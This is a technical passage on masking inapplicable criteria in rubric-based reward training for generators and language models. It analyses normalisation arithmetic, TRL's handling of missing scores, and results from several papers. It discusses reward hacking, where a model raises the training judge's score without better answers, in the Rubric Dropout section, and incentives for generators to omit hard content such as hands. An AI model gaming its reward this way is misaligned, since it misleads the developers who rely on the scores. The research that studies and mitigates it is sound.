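In standard GRPO, the four erasures get advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4 under every rule in the table. A constant fill disappears when training subtracts the group mean. Dividing by the remaining weight has no effect either, because it shrinks the differences and the standard deviation equally. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, prove this for any positive divisor Z that depends only on the mask. If Sᵢ is the masked sum for output i, then

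(Sᵢ/Z − mean of S/Z) / (standard deviation of S/Z) = (Sᵢ − mean of S) / (standard deviation of S)

The proof applies only when every output in the group has the same mask, since otherwise Z would differ between outputs. The rewards must also vary within the group, and training must divide by the group's own standard deviation.

The result changes if training divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch or does not divide at all. The next table gives the advantage of the best attempt at each request, treating the eight attempts as one batch.

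| Training divides by | Masked sum: erase | Masked sum: replace | Masked mean: erase | Masked mean: replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's standard deviation | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| The batch's standard deviation | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

In the last two rows, the masked mean gives the erasure 1.5 times as much influence as the replacement, only because the erasure has two applicable criteria instead of three. Changing the learning rate would not help, because it would scale both updates equally.

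The fill value matters again when the standard deviation is computed over the batch. Filling text alignment with full marks instead of zero moves the erasures' average reward closer to the replacements' average. This lowers the standard deviation and so raises the advantage of both best attempts from 1.09 to 1.37.

The masked sum looks fairer in this table only because the example has equally large differences in the two groups' totals. In general, the comparison depends on whether the criteria rise and fall together. Suppose a prompt has n applicable criteria, each with standard deviation s and weight 1:

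- If the criteria vary independently, the masked sum has standard deviation s√n and the masked mean has s/√n. A prompt with three criteria then gets updates about 22 per cent larger than a prompt with two under the masked sum, and about 18 per cent smaller under the masked mean.
- If the criteria move in perfect step, the masked sum has standard deviation ns and the masked mean has s. The masked mean then treats both prompts equally, while the masked sum favours the one with three criteria by half.

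Real criteria are usually partly correlated, since a botched erasure also tends to look bad. A developer who wants prompts to count equally can either divide by each group's standard deviation, which tends to amplify small differences, or measure how strongly the criteria correlate before choosing a divisor.

The choice also matters for ReFL, which doesn't later divide by a group's spread. The value of a constant fill doesn't affect the gradient there. For an erasure, however, the masked mean halves the gradient of both applicable criteria, and dividing by the full weight of 3 would cut it to a third.

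### Masking before or after normalisation

When the developer normalises each criterion separately, as in GDPO, it also matters whether they apply the mask before or after that step. A zero is the worst possible score on the original scale from 0 to 1, but an average score after normalisation.

If the developer enters zeros for the erasures and then normalises text alignment across all eight attempts, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.37. If the developer normalises across only the four replacements and inserts the zeros afterwards, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.16.

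| Attempt | Zero inserted before normalisation | Zero inserted after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Every erasure | −0.95 | 0 |
| Replace 1 | 1.50 | 1.26 |
| Replace 2 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Replace 3 | 0.68 | −0.63 |
| Replace 4 | 0.41 | −1.26 |

Under the first order, every erasure gets a penalty for failing to match a description the user never gave, and even the worst bowl of fruit gets a positive score. Subtracting each request's mean afterwards would remove the penalty, but it would not fix the scores for the replacements, because the gap between the best and worst bowl of fruit would still be 1.09 instead of 2.53. Text alignment would therefore have less than half its proper influence on the only request where it applies.

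Prompts where the mask removes a criterion should therefore stay out of that criterion's mean and standard deviation. If a share p of the outputs has applicable scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the rest have zeros, the variance is

pσ² + p(1 − p)μ²

The second term depends on how mixed the batch is, not on how well the editor did. In the example, it makes up 91 per cent of the variance. Replacing the zeros for the erasures with the judge's actual scores would not solve the problem, because those scores would still move the mean and the spread.

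Masking before or after normalisation gives the same result when training normalises each criterion within a single prompt's group and the whole group shares one mask. If masking comes first, a masked criterion's scores are all zero across the group, so their mean is zero and normalisation leaves them at zero, given the usual small constant in the divisor.

### How TRL treats a missing score

The GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library leaves out any reward function that returns "None". It does not increase the other functions' weights to compensate, as the source code in *grpo_trainer.py* shows. The documentation does not cover this.

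The trainer first converts each "None" into NaN ("not a number"), a marker for a missing value. A setting with two options determines the next step.

The default option multiplies each score by its fixed weight and adds the results before normalising. The addition skips missing values, so the reward is a masked sum. Unless the user changes a second setting, the code then applies standard GRPO scaling, so rescaling the weights would make no difference. If the user chooses to divide by the batch's standard deviation or not to divide at all, the masked sum behaves as in the lower rows of the earlier table.

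Skipping a value in a sum has the same effect as scoring it zero, and how good a score zero is depends on the function's scale. In Hugging Face's sample code, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so zero is halfway between them. Treating skipped values as zero has no effect when a function returns "None" for every output of a prompt. If the function returned "None" for only some outputs, they would get a middling score on this scale and the worst possible score on a scale from 0 to 1.

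The other option follows the three steps of GDPO. The trainer leaves missing values out of each reward function's group mean and standard deviation, and skips them when it adds the normalised scores, so a "None" now counts as an average score. The setting that chooses between group, batch and no scaling has no effect in this part of the code.

The order is sound, but fixed weights put requests with fewer criteria at a disadvantage. Each criterion has the same spread after normalisation, so a sum of three usually varies more than a sum of two. In the running example, the best erasure gets an advantage of 1.07 and the best replacement gets 1.64. Averaging over the applicable criteria before the last step would give 1.37 and 1.40. TRL computes the standard deviation with one less than the number of outputs, which makes its advantages slightly smaller but does not change the ratio between the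 two requests. Raising the scores' weights separately for each task would make this correction when tasks have different numbers of criteria, but TRL accepts only one weight per function for the whole run.

If every reward function returns "None" for an output, the output gets a reward of zero and the trainer logs a warning with the prompt and response. The mismatched labels in Hugging Face's sample code would trigger this warning, but not if a third function, such as a format check, scored every example.

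TRL handles missing scores in two ways when it logs rewards. For each reward function, it averages only the examples that function scored, so the average remains meaningful when the mix of tasks changes. For the overall reward, it logs the average masked sum, which can rise just because a batch has more prompts with many applicable criteria.

NVIDIA's training library offers a coarser control. According to *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, each training example has a loss multiplier, which can be set to zero to mask out the whole example if, for instance, it is invalid. This suits a corrupted image, but for an ordinary erasure it would discard the scores for visual quality and removal quality along with the score for text alignment.

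### Different rules for measuring and for training

A developer may need one rule for measuring a model's quality and another for training it. In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use both rules in one system, which trains a 4-billion-parameter language model to answer scientific questions. They group each question's criteria into two to five capabilities, such as comparing alternatives or assessing evidence.

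Before each update, the system identifies the weakest capability. The model writes four answers to each question, a judge scores them, and the system averages the scores within each capability. If a criterion has no valid judgement for any of the four answers, the system leaves it out of both the numerator and the denominator, as in a masked mean, but it keeps real scores of zero. The system compares each capability's average with a threshold of 0.75 and can give the model extra guidance on the weakest one, so counting missing criteria as zero could misdirect that guidance. For example, if a capability had two criteria, one scoring 0.8 and the other missing, its average would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, below the threshold.

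During training, the system samples eight answers to each question and normalises each criterion using only the valid scores. It then sets missing scores to zero, so they count as average, and does not redistribute the weights. A capability with two equally weighted criteria, one of them inactive, therefore has half its usual influence. This affects only the balance between capabilities within a question, because a later step scales each question's combined advantages to a common size, much as dividing by the group's standard deviation does in GRPO.

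Fixed weights make sense here because Huang and colleagues count a criterion as inactive if it has fewer than six valid scores out of eight or a standard deviation of 5 per cent of its scale or less. The standard deviation threshold also gives some protection against inapplicable criteria. If text alignment scores on an erasure alternate between 0.10 and 0.12, their standard deviation is 1 per cent of the scale, so the system would discard them instead of amplifying them. The threshold would not exclude an inapplicable criterion whose scores vary widely, such as one that rewards leaving the vase in place.

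The trained model scored 71.9 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, compared with 69.4 for a simpler method that averages over the active criteria. The two methods also differ in how they sample answers and assign credit, so we can't tell from these scores whether redistributing weights helps or hurts.

The paper's own evaluations count a missing judgement as zero on ResearchQA but leave it out on another benchmark, RubricHub. Suppose an answer meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria, but the judge returns an unreadable verdict on one of the eight. The answer would score 70 per cent under the first rule and 78 per cent under the second. Omission is fairer if the failure is random, but it could inflate the score of a model whose answers are hard to judge. Neither objection applies to a criterion that was irrelevant from the start, which should be left out.

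*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the masked mean to medical evaluation. Specialists wrote templates for the criteria and included each criterion only where the patient's records supported it. The benchmark covers 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat, at up to six stages of care, and scores five aspects of each answer separately. If n criteria apply to an aspect, each is worth 100/n points. An answer gets full points for meeting a criterion, half for partly meeting it if the rubric allows that, and none for an omission. For three of the five aspects, an explicit error subtracts half the criterion's points. The total is limited to between 0 and 100.

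Zhang and colleagues need a common scale because they average scores over patients with different numbers of criteria. But on this scale, the same omission loses 25 points when four criteria apply and 5 points when twenty do. If a developer used these scores as a training reward, the floor at zero would also hide differences between bad answers. With four criteria, an answer with three errors and one success would total −12.5 points and an answer with four errors would total −50, but both would score 0.

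### Why the whole group shares a mask

*Rubric Dropout* uses masks to remove criteria that do apply. Yang and colleagues wanted to limit reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from the training judge without writing better answers. At each training step, their method drops a random fraction of a prompt's criteria, keeps at least three, and calculates the masked mean of those it keeps. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then raises the reward only on steps that keep that criterion.

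All 16 answers to a prompt share one mask. The software derives it from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so the mask changes when the prompt comes up again. The answers have to share a mask because different masks could give identical answers different rewards. Suppose a group consisted of two identical copies of the second replacement attempt, with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. If one copy's mask dropped removal quality, its mean would be 0.75. If the other's dropped text alignment, its mean would be 0.55. The copies would then get advantages of +1 and −1.

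Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with an average of about 30 criteria per prompt. A cheap judge model supplied the reward, and every 20 steps both it and a stronger judge graded answers to questions from separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent.

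The next table gives the 8-billion-parameter models' average scores from the stronger judge late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| About 60% | 27.7% | not tested |

The scientific gain is substantial. The medical gains are harder to trust, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration only once. The exception was the medical model with 4 billion parameters, which they trained twice with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 per cent in one run, three points above the 23.2 per cent it scored without dropout, but only 23.1 per cent in the other.

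These results suggest that training can tolerate some mistakes in a mask, but they do not show that masking inapplicable criteria helps, because the dropped criteria were applicable. Dropping half the criteria barely changed the training judge's score on the full rubric, which was 97.6 per cent in the medical run compared with 98.0 per cent without dropout. However, the omissions were random, so each criterion kept its share of the influence over many steps. If a faulty rule removes the same criterion from a prompt every time, the model never learns that requirement from that prompt.

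Masking can also fail when criteria are near-duplicates. If two criteria express the same requirement and the software drops each independently half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. The same precaution makes sense for inapplicable criteria, because masking text alignment on an erasure achieves little if the rubric also asks whether the image shows the subject named in the prompt. In the reported comparisons, grouping raised the stronger judge's score by between 0.8 and 2.8 points. The largest gain came from the later pair of runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model. In the earlier pair, dropping criteria independently had scored higher, at 26.2 per cent compared with 25.1 per cent for grouping.

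## Setting the mask from the task or the prompt

If a mask depends only on the request, developers can compute it once before training, store it with the data and have people check it. The same mask then applies to every output for a given prompt. The methods that need the least compute look up a task label or dataset name, while the most detailed have a language model read every prompt.

### Task labels and dataset tags

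*TLive-Omni* (2026) describes a language model for live shopping broadcasts that also takes in images, video and sound. During reinforcement learning, each reward function has a list of the tasks it applies to. If an example's task is not on the list, the function returns a marker instead of a score. The system drops that function and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, which gives a masked mean. The lists contain tasks rather than input types because a product image may come with a question to answer in one example and text to transcribe in another.

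The same rule drops any score that is not a valid number, and that check depends on the output. Two identical answers can therefore get different masks and different rewards. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all answers to a prompt the same mask.

An image generator, *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), uses the source of each prompt as its mask in part of its training. A model of human preference scores images for one set of prompts. For a second set, which asks for pictures containing text, software reads the text in the image and counts how often each English word or Chinese character appears:

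score = Σ min(requested count, found count) / Σ max(requested count, found count)

If a prompt asks for "fresh bread" and the image shows "fresh fresh bread", the score is 2/3. Training alternates between the two sets, so the two scores don't need a common scale. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly tags each prompt with the one reward used to score its images, whereas Gong and colleagues attach a list of criteria to each task. But a single tag also excludes criteria that do apply. A poster needs correct spelling and a good layout, but if its prompt comes from the text set, the layout isn't rewarded.

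For editing, *SenseNova-U1.5* bases the mask on the instruction. A judge scores every edit on instruction following, execution of the change, overall visual quality and preservation of the rest of the picture. It adds a score for text only if the instruction changes text. Because the reward is the lowest applicable score, a zero for text on a request to recolour a car would reduce the reward for every attempt to zero.

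If the requested change is not visible, there is no execution to judge, but the system sets the execution score to zero and keeps it in the calculation instead of masking it. The instruction required a change, so its absence counts as an editing failure.

### Labelling every prompt

Task labels cannot distinguish between two requests for the same task when one leaves more to the generator's discretion. To make this distinction, Ban and colleagues used a prompt-level mask, and they measured its effect. They trained two image generators, FLUX.2 [dev] (32 billion parameters) and Ideogram 4 (9.3 billion), on 10,000 prompts from users of Arena, a site where people vote between images from two models without knowing which model made which.

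Their reward has three main terms. One is a preference score, which predicts how people would vote. The team tried two models for it, the publicly available PickScore and their own Arena reward model, trained on about 5 million votes. Training on preference alone worked poorly because the generator learned to make attractive pictures that left out requested content. The best checkpoint trained only on the Arena reward beat the original generator in 50.7 per cent of comparisons, and the best one trained only on PickScore did so in 46.1 per cent.

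The faithfulness score covers content that should be present. A language model split the prompts into 182,230 yes/no questions, about 18 per prompt. During training, a judge model with 27 billion parameters answers the prompt's questions for each image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. If an object is missing, a question about its colour counts as failed. The preference and faithfulness scores apply to every prompt.

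The constraint score, which covers content that should be absent, needs a mask. Before training, a language model reads each prompt once, labels it and writes its constraint questions.

| Label | When it applies | Example | Constraint questions | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The prompt leaves no room for additions | "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" | Each stated exclusion, the background, the style, and any prominent unrequested content | 3,140 |
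| Neutral | Between the other two | Seattle in the style of Richard Scarry, with three named landmarks | Only restrictions that the prompt states | 4,443 |
| Open | A short or evocative prompt invites additions | "cat in red moccasins" | None | 2,405 |

Labelling failed for the other 12 prompts. The constraint score counts only for strict prompts, about 31 per cent of the total, so it does not penalise legitimate additions such as the woman and the flowers on the Impressionist country road.

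The reward for an image is

R = z_pref + z_faith + g · z_constr

where each z is a score after normalisation over the batch, and g is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise. The mask comes after normalisation and is the same for all 24 images of a prompt, so the zero can't favour one over another.

However, the mean and standard deviation still include constraint scores that the mask then discards. On average, only about 15 of the 48 prompts in a batch are strict. If most of the others get nearly full marks on a few easy questions, they could shrink the standard deviation and so exaggerate differences on the strict prompts.

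The Ideogram 4 team added a text-rendering score because post-training had damaged the model's ability to write legible text. A vision-language model transcribes the text in each image without seeing the prompt, and the system compares the transcription with each phrase the user requested. An exact match contributes 50 per cent of a phrase's score, general similarity 30 per cent and the share of its words recovered 20 per cent. When the user requests no text, the system omits this score instead of setting it to zero.

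### Detectors that act as vetoes

Ban and colleagues chose their two detectors, for stray text and for unwanted photorealism, after examining 205 failures from the first round of training. The text detector checks one image. The photorealism detector compares the new image with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, because it is hard to tell from a single image whether it is too realistic. The judge compares each pair in both orders to reduce bias towards the first or second image.

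A detector should count towards the reward only when the behaviour it detects would be a fault, and a language model decides this for each prompt in advance. In practice, the mask seems to matter mainly for photorealism. The text detector is active on every sample in the paper's worked examples, while the photorealism detector is active because each prompt specifies a non-photographic style.

An applicable detector that fires changes the preference score as follows:

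new z_pref = z_pref − max(z_pref, 0)

A preference score of 1.2 therefore becomes 0, and a score of −0.4 stays at −0.4. The team gave no bonus for passing the detectors because a bonus would give the generator another target to exploit. They also trained a version that added the detector results as another reward term with weight 1. Under the main judge, the veto version won 63.5 per cent of comparisons with the original generator and the additive version 52.6 per cent. With PickScore, the figures were 57.1 and 41.9 per cent.

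A veto can do harm when it is applied to the wrong prompt, because it removes only positive preference scores. Suppose a user asks for a photograph and the generator makes four equally faithful images, with preference scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the highest-scoring image looks more photographic than the original generator's attempt, an unmasked detector cuts its score to 0. The second image then has the highest reward, and training favours a worse photograph.

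### How much the masks helped

To measure the effect, the team generated images for 1,000 evaluation prompts with both the trained and the original FLUX.2. A language-model judge compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The trained generator scored 1 for winning both times, 0.5 for a split and 0 for losing both times, so an average of 50 per cent means no overall improvement. Gemini-3.5-flash was the main judge, and GPT-5.4 also judged the same checkpoints.

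| Masked part of the reward | Preference model | Judge | Win rate without mask (%) | Win rate with mask (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint score | Arena | Gemini | 60.46 | 64.16 | 3.70 |
| Constraint score | PickScore | Gemini | 52.00 | 58.10 | 6.10 |
| Constraint score | Arena | GPT | 55.55 | 56.15 | 0.60 |
| Constraint score | PickScore | GPT | 49.85 | 61.05 | 11.20 |
| Detectors | Arena | Gemini | 55.91 | 63.46 | 7.55 |
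| Detectors | PickScore | Gemini | 56.95 | 57.10 | 0.15 |
| Detectors | Arena | GPT | 50.00 | 56.70 | 6.70 |
| Detectors | PickScore | GPT | 55.15 | 58.45 | 3.30 |

Masking did better in all eight comparisons, with gains ranging from nearly zero to 11 points. The setting where it helps most depends on the judge. The paper's text reports larger gains for the detector mask with the Arena reward, 10.86 points under Gemini and 9.40 under GPT, but these figures match the difference between the veto and additive versions, so they seem to come from the wrong comparison.

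A generator trained without any constraint score is another useful comparison for both versions. The team had one, a reimplementation of their earlier recipe that uses the same training prompts and faithfulness questions. They also tested the generators on 791 prompts from a public benchmark that they had not used for training or for choosing checkpoints.

| Use of the constraint score | Arena reward, Gemini (%) | PickScore, Gemini (%) | Public benchmark prompts (%) |
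|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.6 |
| Every prompt | 60.5 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| Strict prompts only | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

With PickScore, scoring constraints on every prompt was worse than not scoring them. The mask removed that loss but added only 0.4 points over the baseline. The pattern was similar on the public benchmark. With the Arena reward, the masked constraint score gave a clearer improvement of 5.3 points. (The paper's text attributes gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points over the baseline to this stage, but those are the gains of the final model, which averages two sets of trained weights.) These results suggest that the mask's most consistent benefit was preventing a useful criterion from lowering performance on prompts where it doesn't apply.

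In the example images, the generator trained with constraints on every prompt removed unwanted decoration, but it also replaced a harmless background with plain white.

The checklists do not fully explain this. Open prompts have no constraint questions, and neutral prompts have them only for restrictions they state. If the unmasked run used the same lists, it should rarely have penalised a legitimate addition. Using the strict list on every prompt would explain the white background better. Coarse scoring is another possible cause. The lists average only 2.6 questions per prompt, and when a list has only one question, one mistaken answer from the judge moves the score from 1 to 0.

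Training with masked detectors did not raise the overall win rate under Gemini. The generator trained with them won 63.5 per cent of comparisons with the Arena reward and 57.1 per cent with PickScore, while the generator trained without detectors won 64.2 and 58.1 per cent. The detectors did change which comparisons the generator won. Clean text accounted for 9 per cent of its wins, compared with 3 per cent without detectors. With the Arena reward, the generator trained without detectors clearly lost on 204 prompts and the one trained with them on 234, but only 92 prompts were common to both. Averaging the two models' weights raised the win rate to 66.0 per cent with the Arena reward and 62.6 per cent with PickScore.

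The paper gives these 95 per cent confidence intervals for the masked runs:

| Masked part of the reward | Arena, Gemini (%) | PickScore, Gemini (%) | Arena, GPT (%) | PickScore, GPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint score | 61.7–66.6 | 55.4–60.7 | 53.9–58.4 | 58.7–63.4 |
| Detectors | 60.9–66.0 | 54.5–59.7 | 54.4–58.9 | 56.2–60.7 |

Gains of 0.15 and 0.60 points are far too small to distinguish from zero with intervals this wide. For the Arena reward under Gemini, the unmasked runs have intervals of 58.0 to 63.0 per cent for the constraint score and 53.3 to 58.6 per cent for the detectors. If the masked and unmasked results were independent, the gain of 3.70 points would have an interval of about 0.2 to 7.2 points, and the gain of 7.55 points one of about 3.9 to 11.2. Both generators answered the same prompts, so the true intervals may be narrower.

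These intervals reflect only the choice of evaluation prompts. Ban and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the result varies between training runs. They also saved five checkpoints from each run and reported the one with the highest Gemini win rate on the same 1,000 prompts. This tends to inflate every win rate and could widen or narrow a gap by chance. The public benchmark is a useful check because it was not used to choose checkpoints, and the gap there was larger, at 6.5 points.

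On Arena's public leaderboard, which ranks generators by human votes, FLUX.2's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 after training with the masked constraint score and to 1,202 after weight averaging. These votes support the whole recipe, but they don't show how much the mask contributed, because voters saw no model trained with the unmasked score. For Ideogram 4, adding the masked constraint score raised the win rate from 40.1 to 55.3 per cent with the Arena reward and from 52.4 to 53.7 per cent with PickScore, but again there was no unmasked run for comparison.

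### When the label is wrong

Two of the authors labelled 400 evaluation prompts themselves without seeing the language model's labels. The table compares the results.

| Model's label | Humans: strict | Humans: neutral | Humans: open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 12 | 8 | 120 |
| Neutral | 21 | 128 | 11 | 160 |
| Open | 1 | 36 | 83 | 120 |
| Total | 122 | 176 | 102 | 400 |

The human and model labels agree on 311 prompts, or 77.8 per cent. The mask depends only on whether a prompt is labelled strict, so confusing neutral with open has no effect on it. When those two labels are merged, agreement rises to 89.5 per cent, but a model that never answered "strict" would already agree with the human labels on 69.5 per cent of prompts.

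Of the 120 prompts that the model marked strict, 20 were not, or about one in six. It also missed 22 of the 122 strict prompts, or 18 per cent. If the training labels have similar error rates, about 520 of the 3,140 prompts marked strict are not strict, and about 600 strict prompts are not marked as such.

Wrongly labeling a prompt as strict adds a penalty that the user's request does not justify. Suppose the model marks "cat in red moccasins" as strict, and the generator makes four equally faithful images, two of the cat in a garden and two of it against a plain wall.

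| Image | Preference | Constraint | Total with false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden 1 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Garden 2 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Plain wall 1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Plain wall 2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The mean total is −0.5, so the image people would like best now has an advantage of zero, and training favours a plain one. The language model writes the questions in the same step as the label, so a prompt falsely marked strict also gets questions, about the background and unrequested objects, that an open prompt would never get.

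If the mask fails to recognise a strict prompt, it removes a useful signal. When someone asks for a spaceship with no background and the mask drops the constraint score, the generator may earn a higher preference score by adding a colourful nebula. The faithfulness score can partly compensate. For a logo with no background, for example, the faithfulness and constraint checklists both include a check for a plain background. The faithfulness score helps less when the prompt asks for a minimalist picture, because the prompt may not name anything to leave out.

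The reported gains already include the effects of such errors, since the masked generators were trained with the language model's labels. A better classifier might increase the gains, but the paper does not compare masks of different accuracy.

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's task into steps, each with its own reward, and activates only the current step's reward. A vision-language model monitors the robot and triggers the move to the next step, so the mask changes during an attempt instead of staying fixed for the prompt. In tests where a rule based on the simulator's internal data triggered the move instead, robots succeeded in 67.8 per cent of attempts with only the current step's reward active and in 42.8 per cent with all the rewards active at once. The second version also lacked a bonus for completing each step, so the mask may not explain the whole difference.

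Across a wider set of 75 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 58.8 per cent using the rule for the decision and 49.0 per cent using the vision-language model. The model did better on tasks with fluids or flexible objects such as cloth, where it is hard to write a rule for when a step is complete.

The harm from a gate error probably depends on its direction. If the gate accepts an unfinished step, it switches off the reward the robot still needs and switches on one it is not ready for, while rejecting a finished step mostly causes a delay. A false strict label should do less harm than accepting an unfinished step, because it adds a wrong score without removing the right ones.

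Choosing the reward at random is an extreme form of mask error. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose a reward function for each request, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer or a reward model for conversation. Choosing the function at random instead made the trained language models do worse on almost every test set.

A separate test of the choice among 50 reward models used 400 examples, each with one good response and three worse ones. An example passed if the chosen reward model gave the good response more than half of the total score after a standard rescaling.

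| How the reward model was chosen | Examples passed |
|---|---|
| At random | 78.4% |
| Best single model every time | 87.2% |
| By GPT-4o | 88.2% |
| By GPT-5.1 | 90.4% |
| Perfect choice every time | 93.5% |

Letting GPT-4o choose a reward model for each request scored only one point higher than using the same good reward model throughout, while choosing at random scored almost nine points lower. Such selection therefore needs to be fairly accurate to be worthwhile.

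### Softer masks

Letting other evidence override the mask can reduce the harm from masking errors. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Masked IRL* on a robot arm that hands over a mug of coffee. The robot learns a reward function from demonstrations and spoken-style instructions, such as "Stay away from the laptop". Nineteen numbers describe the scene, including the positions of the arm, the laptop and the person. A language model marks each number as relevant to the instruction or not, so the mask applies to the reward function's inputs rather than its criteria.

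The hard version replaces every irrelevant number with zero. The soft version leaves all the numbers in place and adds a penalty during training:

total loss = demonstration loss + λ · Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

Here r is the learned reward, s is the list of numbers describing the scene, and mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant. Training adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises the reward function if its output changes, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. If the mask wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant but the demonstrations keep avoiding the laptop, the reward function can still use the position to fit the demonstrations, though it incurs some penalty. The hard version removes the position, so the reward function can't use it.

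When Hwang and colleagues supplied correct masks, both versions beat a baseline that received the instruction but no mask. With masks from the language model, the hard version did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the soft version still beat the baseline. Overall, the soft version was up to 15 per cent better than the baseline at identifying which of two movements the user would prefer. The baseline needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the soft version to reach comparable performance, and the hard version needed up to 33 per cent more than the soft version.

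They also used the learned rewards to choose movements for a real robot, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best available. The soft version's shortfall was 59.4 per cent smaller than the baseline's with correct masks and 44.8 per cent smaller with masks from the language model.

Mask quality depended heavily on the instruction's wording. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask keeps.

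| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model using the demonstration | 0.705 | 0.882 |

Hwang and colleagues suggest that hard masking failed because it removed numbers that might have been relevant. The perfect recall on clear instructions fits that explanation poorly, since it means the mask kept everything relevant. But the figures in the table come from an experiment with six simple preferences, each about a single object. The main comparison used preferences with up to five features, where the language model may have missed more.

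A developer could soften a mask by using the classifier's confidence as a weight. For instance, if the classifier gives a prompt a 60 per cent probability of being strict, the constraint score could have a weight of 0.6. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes an early reward model for text that works in a related way. A small network reads the prompt and gives each criterion a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight on a prompt that might provoke a dangerous answer and a small one on a mathematics problem. The weights come from a softmax, which can make them very small but never exactly zero.

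Whether such weights protect a generator depends on how training scales the rewards. Ban and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a weight of 0.6 reduces the influence of a doubtful constraint score by roughly 40 per cent. If training instead divides by each group's own standard deviation, any weight above zero, however small, gives the doubtful score full influence when the images in a group tie on everything else.

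## Criteria whose relevance depends on the output

Hand anatomy matters only if an image shows hands, and a dog's colour only if it shows a dog. The mask for such a criterion depends on the generated image, so images from the same prompt can have different masks. The masked sum and the masked mean can then rank those images differently, even under standard GRPO.

### When leaving something out pays

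Suppose a reward has three equally weighted criteria, and the third is hand anatomy. Output A scores 1, 1 and 0.4. Output B scores 1 and 1 but shows no hands, so the third criterion does not apply.

| Rule for the missing score | Output A | Output B | Preferred output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked mean | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| Masked sum | 2.4 | 2.0 | A |
| Count it as failed, then average | 0.80 | 0.67 | A |

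The last two rows show the same rule on different scales. If A and B are the only outputs in their group, one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1. The masked mean then pushes the generator towards leaving out hands as strongly as towards any real improvement.

More generally, if an image's scores on the other n criteria average a, including one more criterion with score s changes the masked mean by (s − a)/(n + 1). Leaving out the difficult thing therefore raises the masked mean whenever the generator does it less well than everything else, which is usually why a developer added the criterion.

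The masked sum has the opposite bias. Any hands that score above zero raise the total, so a generator can increase its reward by adding hands to pictures that didn't need them. The table uses four images of the market to illustrate both biases and a third rule that avoids them. In the last column, the developer normalises the hand scores over only the images that show hands, then gives the other images zero for hands, as TRL's GDPO option does.

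| Image | Hand score | Masked mean | Masked sum | Normalised hand score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands drawn well | 0.8 | 0.93 | 2.8 | +1 |
| Hands drawn badly | 0.4 | 0.80 | 2.4 | −1 |
| No hands | – | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0 |
| No hands | – | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0 |

The masked mean ranks an image without hands above even one with well-drawn hands, while the masked sum ranks it below even one with badly drawn hands. With normalised scores, it ranks between the two. Images with hands then have an average score of zero on this criterion, so the criterion doesn't push the generator towards or away from including hands. This works for a market scene but is too lenient for a portrait of a pianist at the keyboard, where an image that crops out the hands would still score higher than one that draws them badly.

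The pianist prompt requires hands, but the market prompt does not. This suggests that when an output lacks the feature a criterion evaluates, developers should mask the criterion only if the prompt did not require that feature. If no hands appear, the hand criterion should therefore score zero for the pianist and be masked for the market scene.

Applying the rule requires a decision about the prompt and another about the image. The second decision creates its own loophole, because the judge may not recognise severely malformed hands as hands and may report that the image has none, in which case the criterion is not applied to the worst cases.

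The arithmetic shows an incentive to omit hands, which is weaker evidence than observed behaviour. Training can reinforce omission only if the generator already produces some images without hands. The white backgrounds that appeared when Ban and colleagues scored constraints on every prompt seem to be a related problem, since an empty background contains nothing that could break a constraint. The same paper includes an example of the opposite bias, toward adding content. A prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness scores, with no penalty for unrequested content, also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that extra objects make the requested content easier to recognise. These are individual images, so they don't show how often either problem occurs.

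### Checklists with prerequisites

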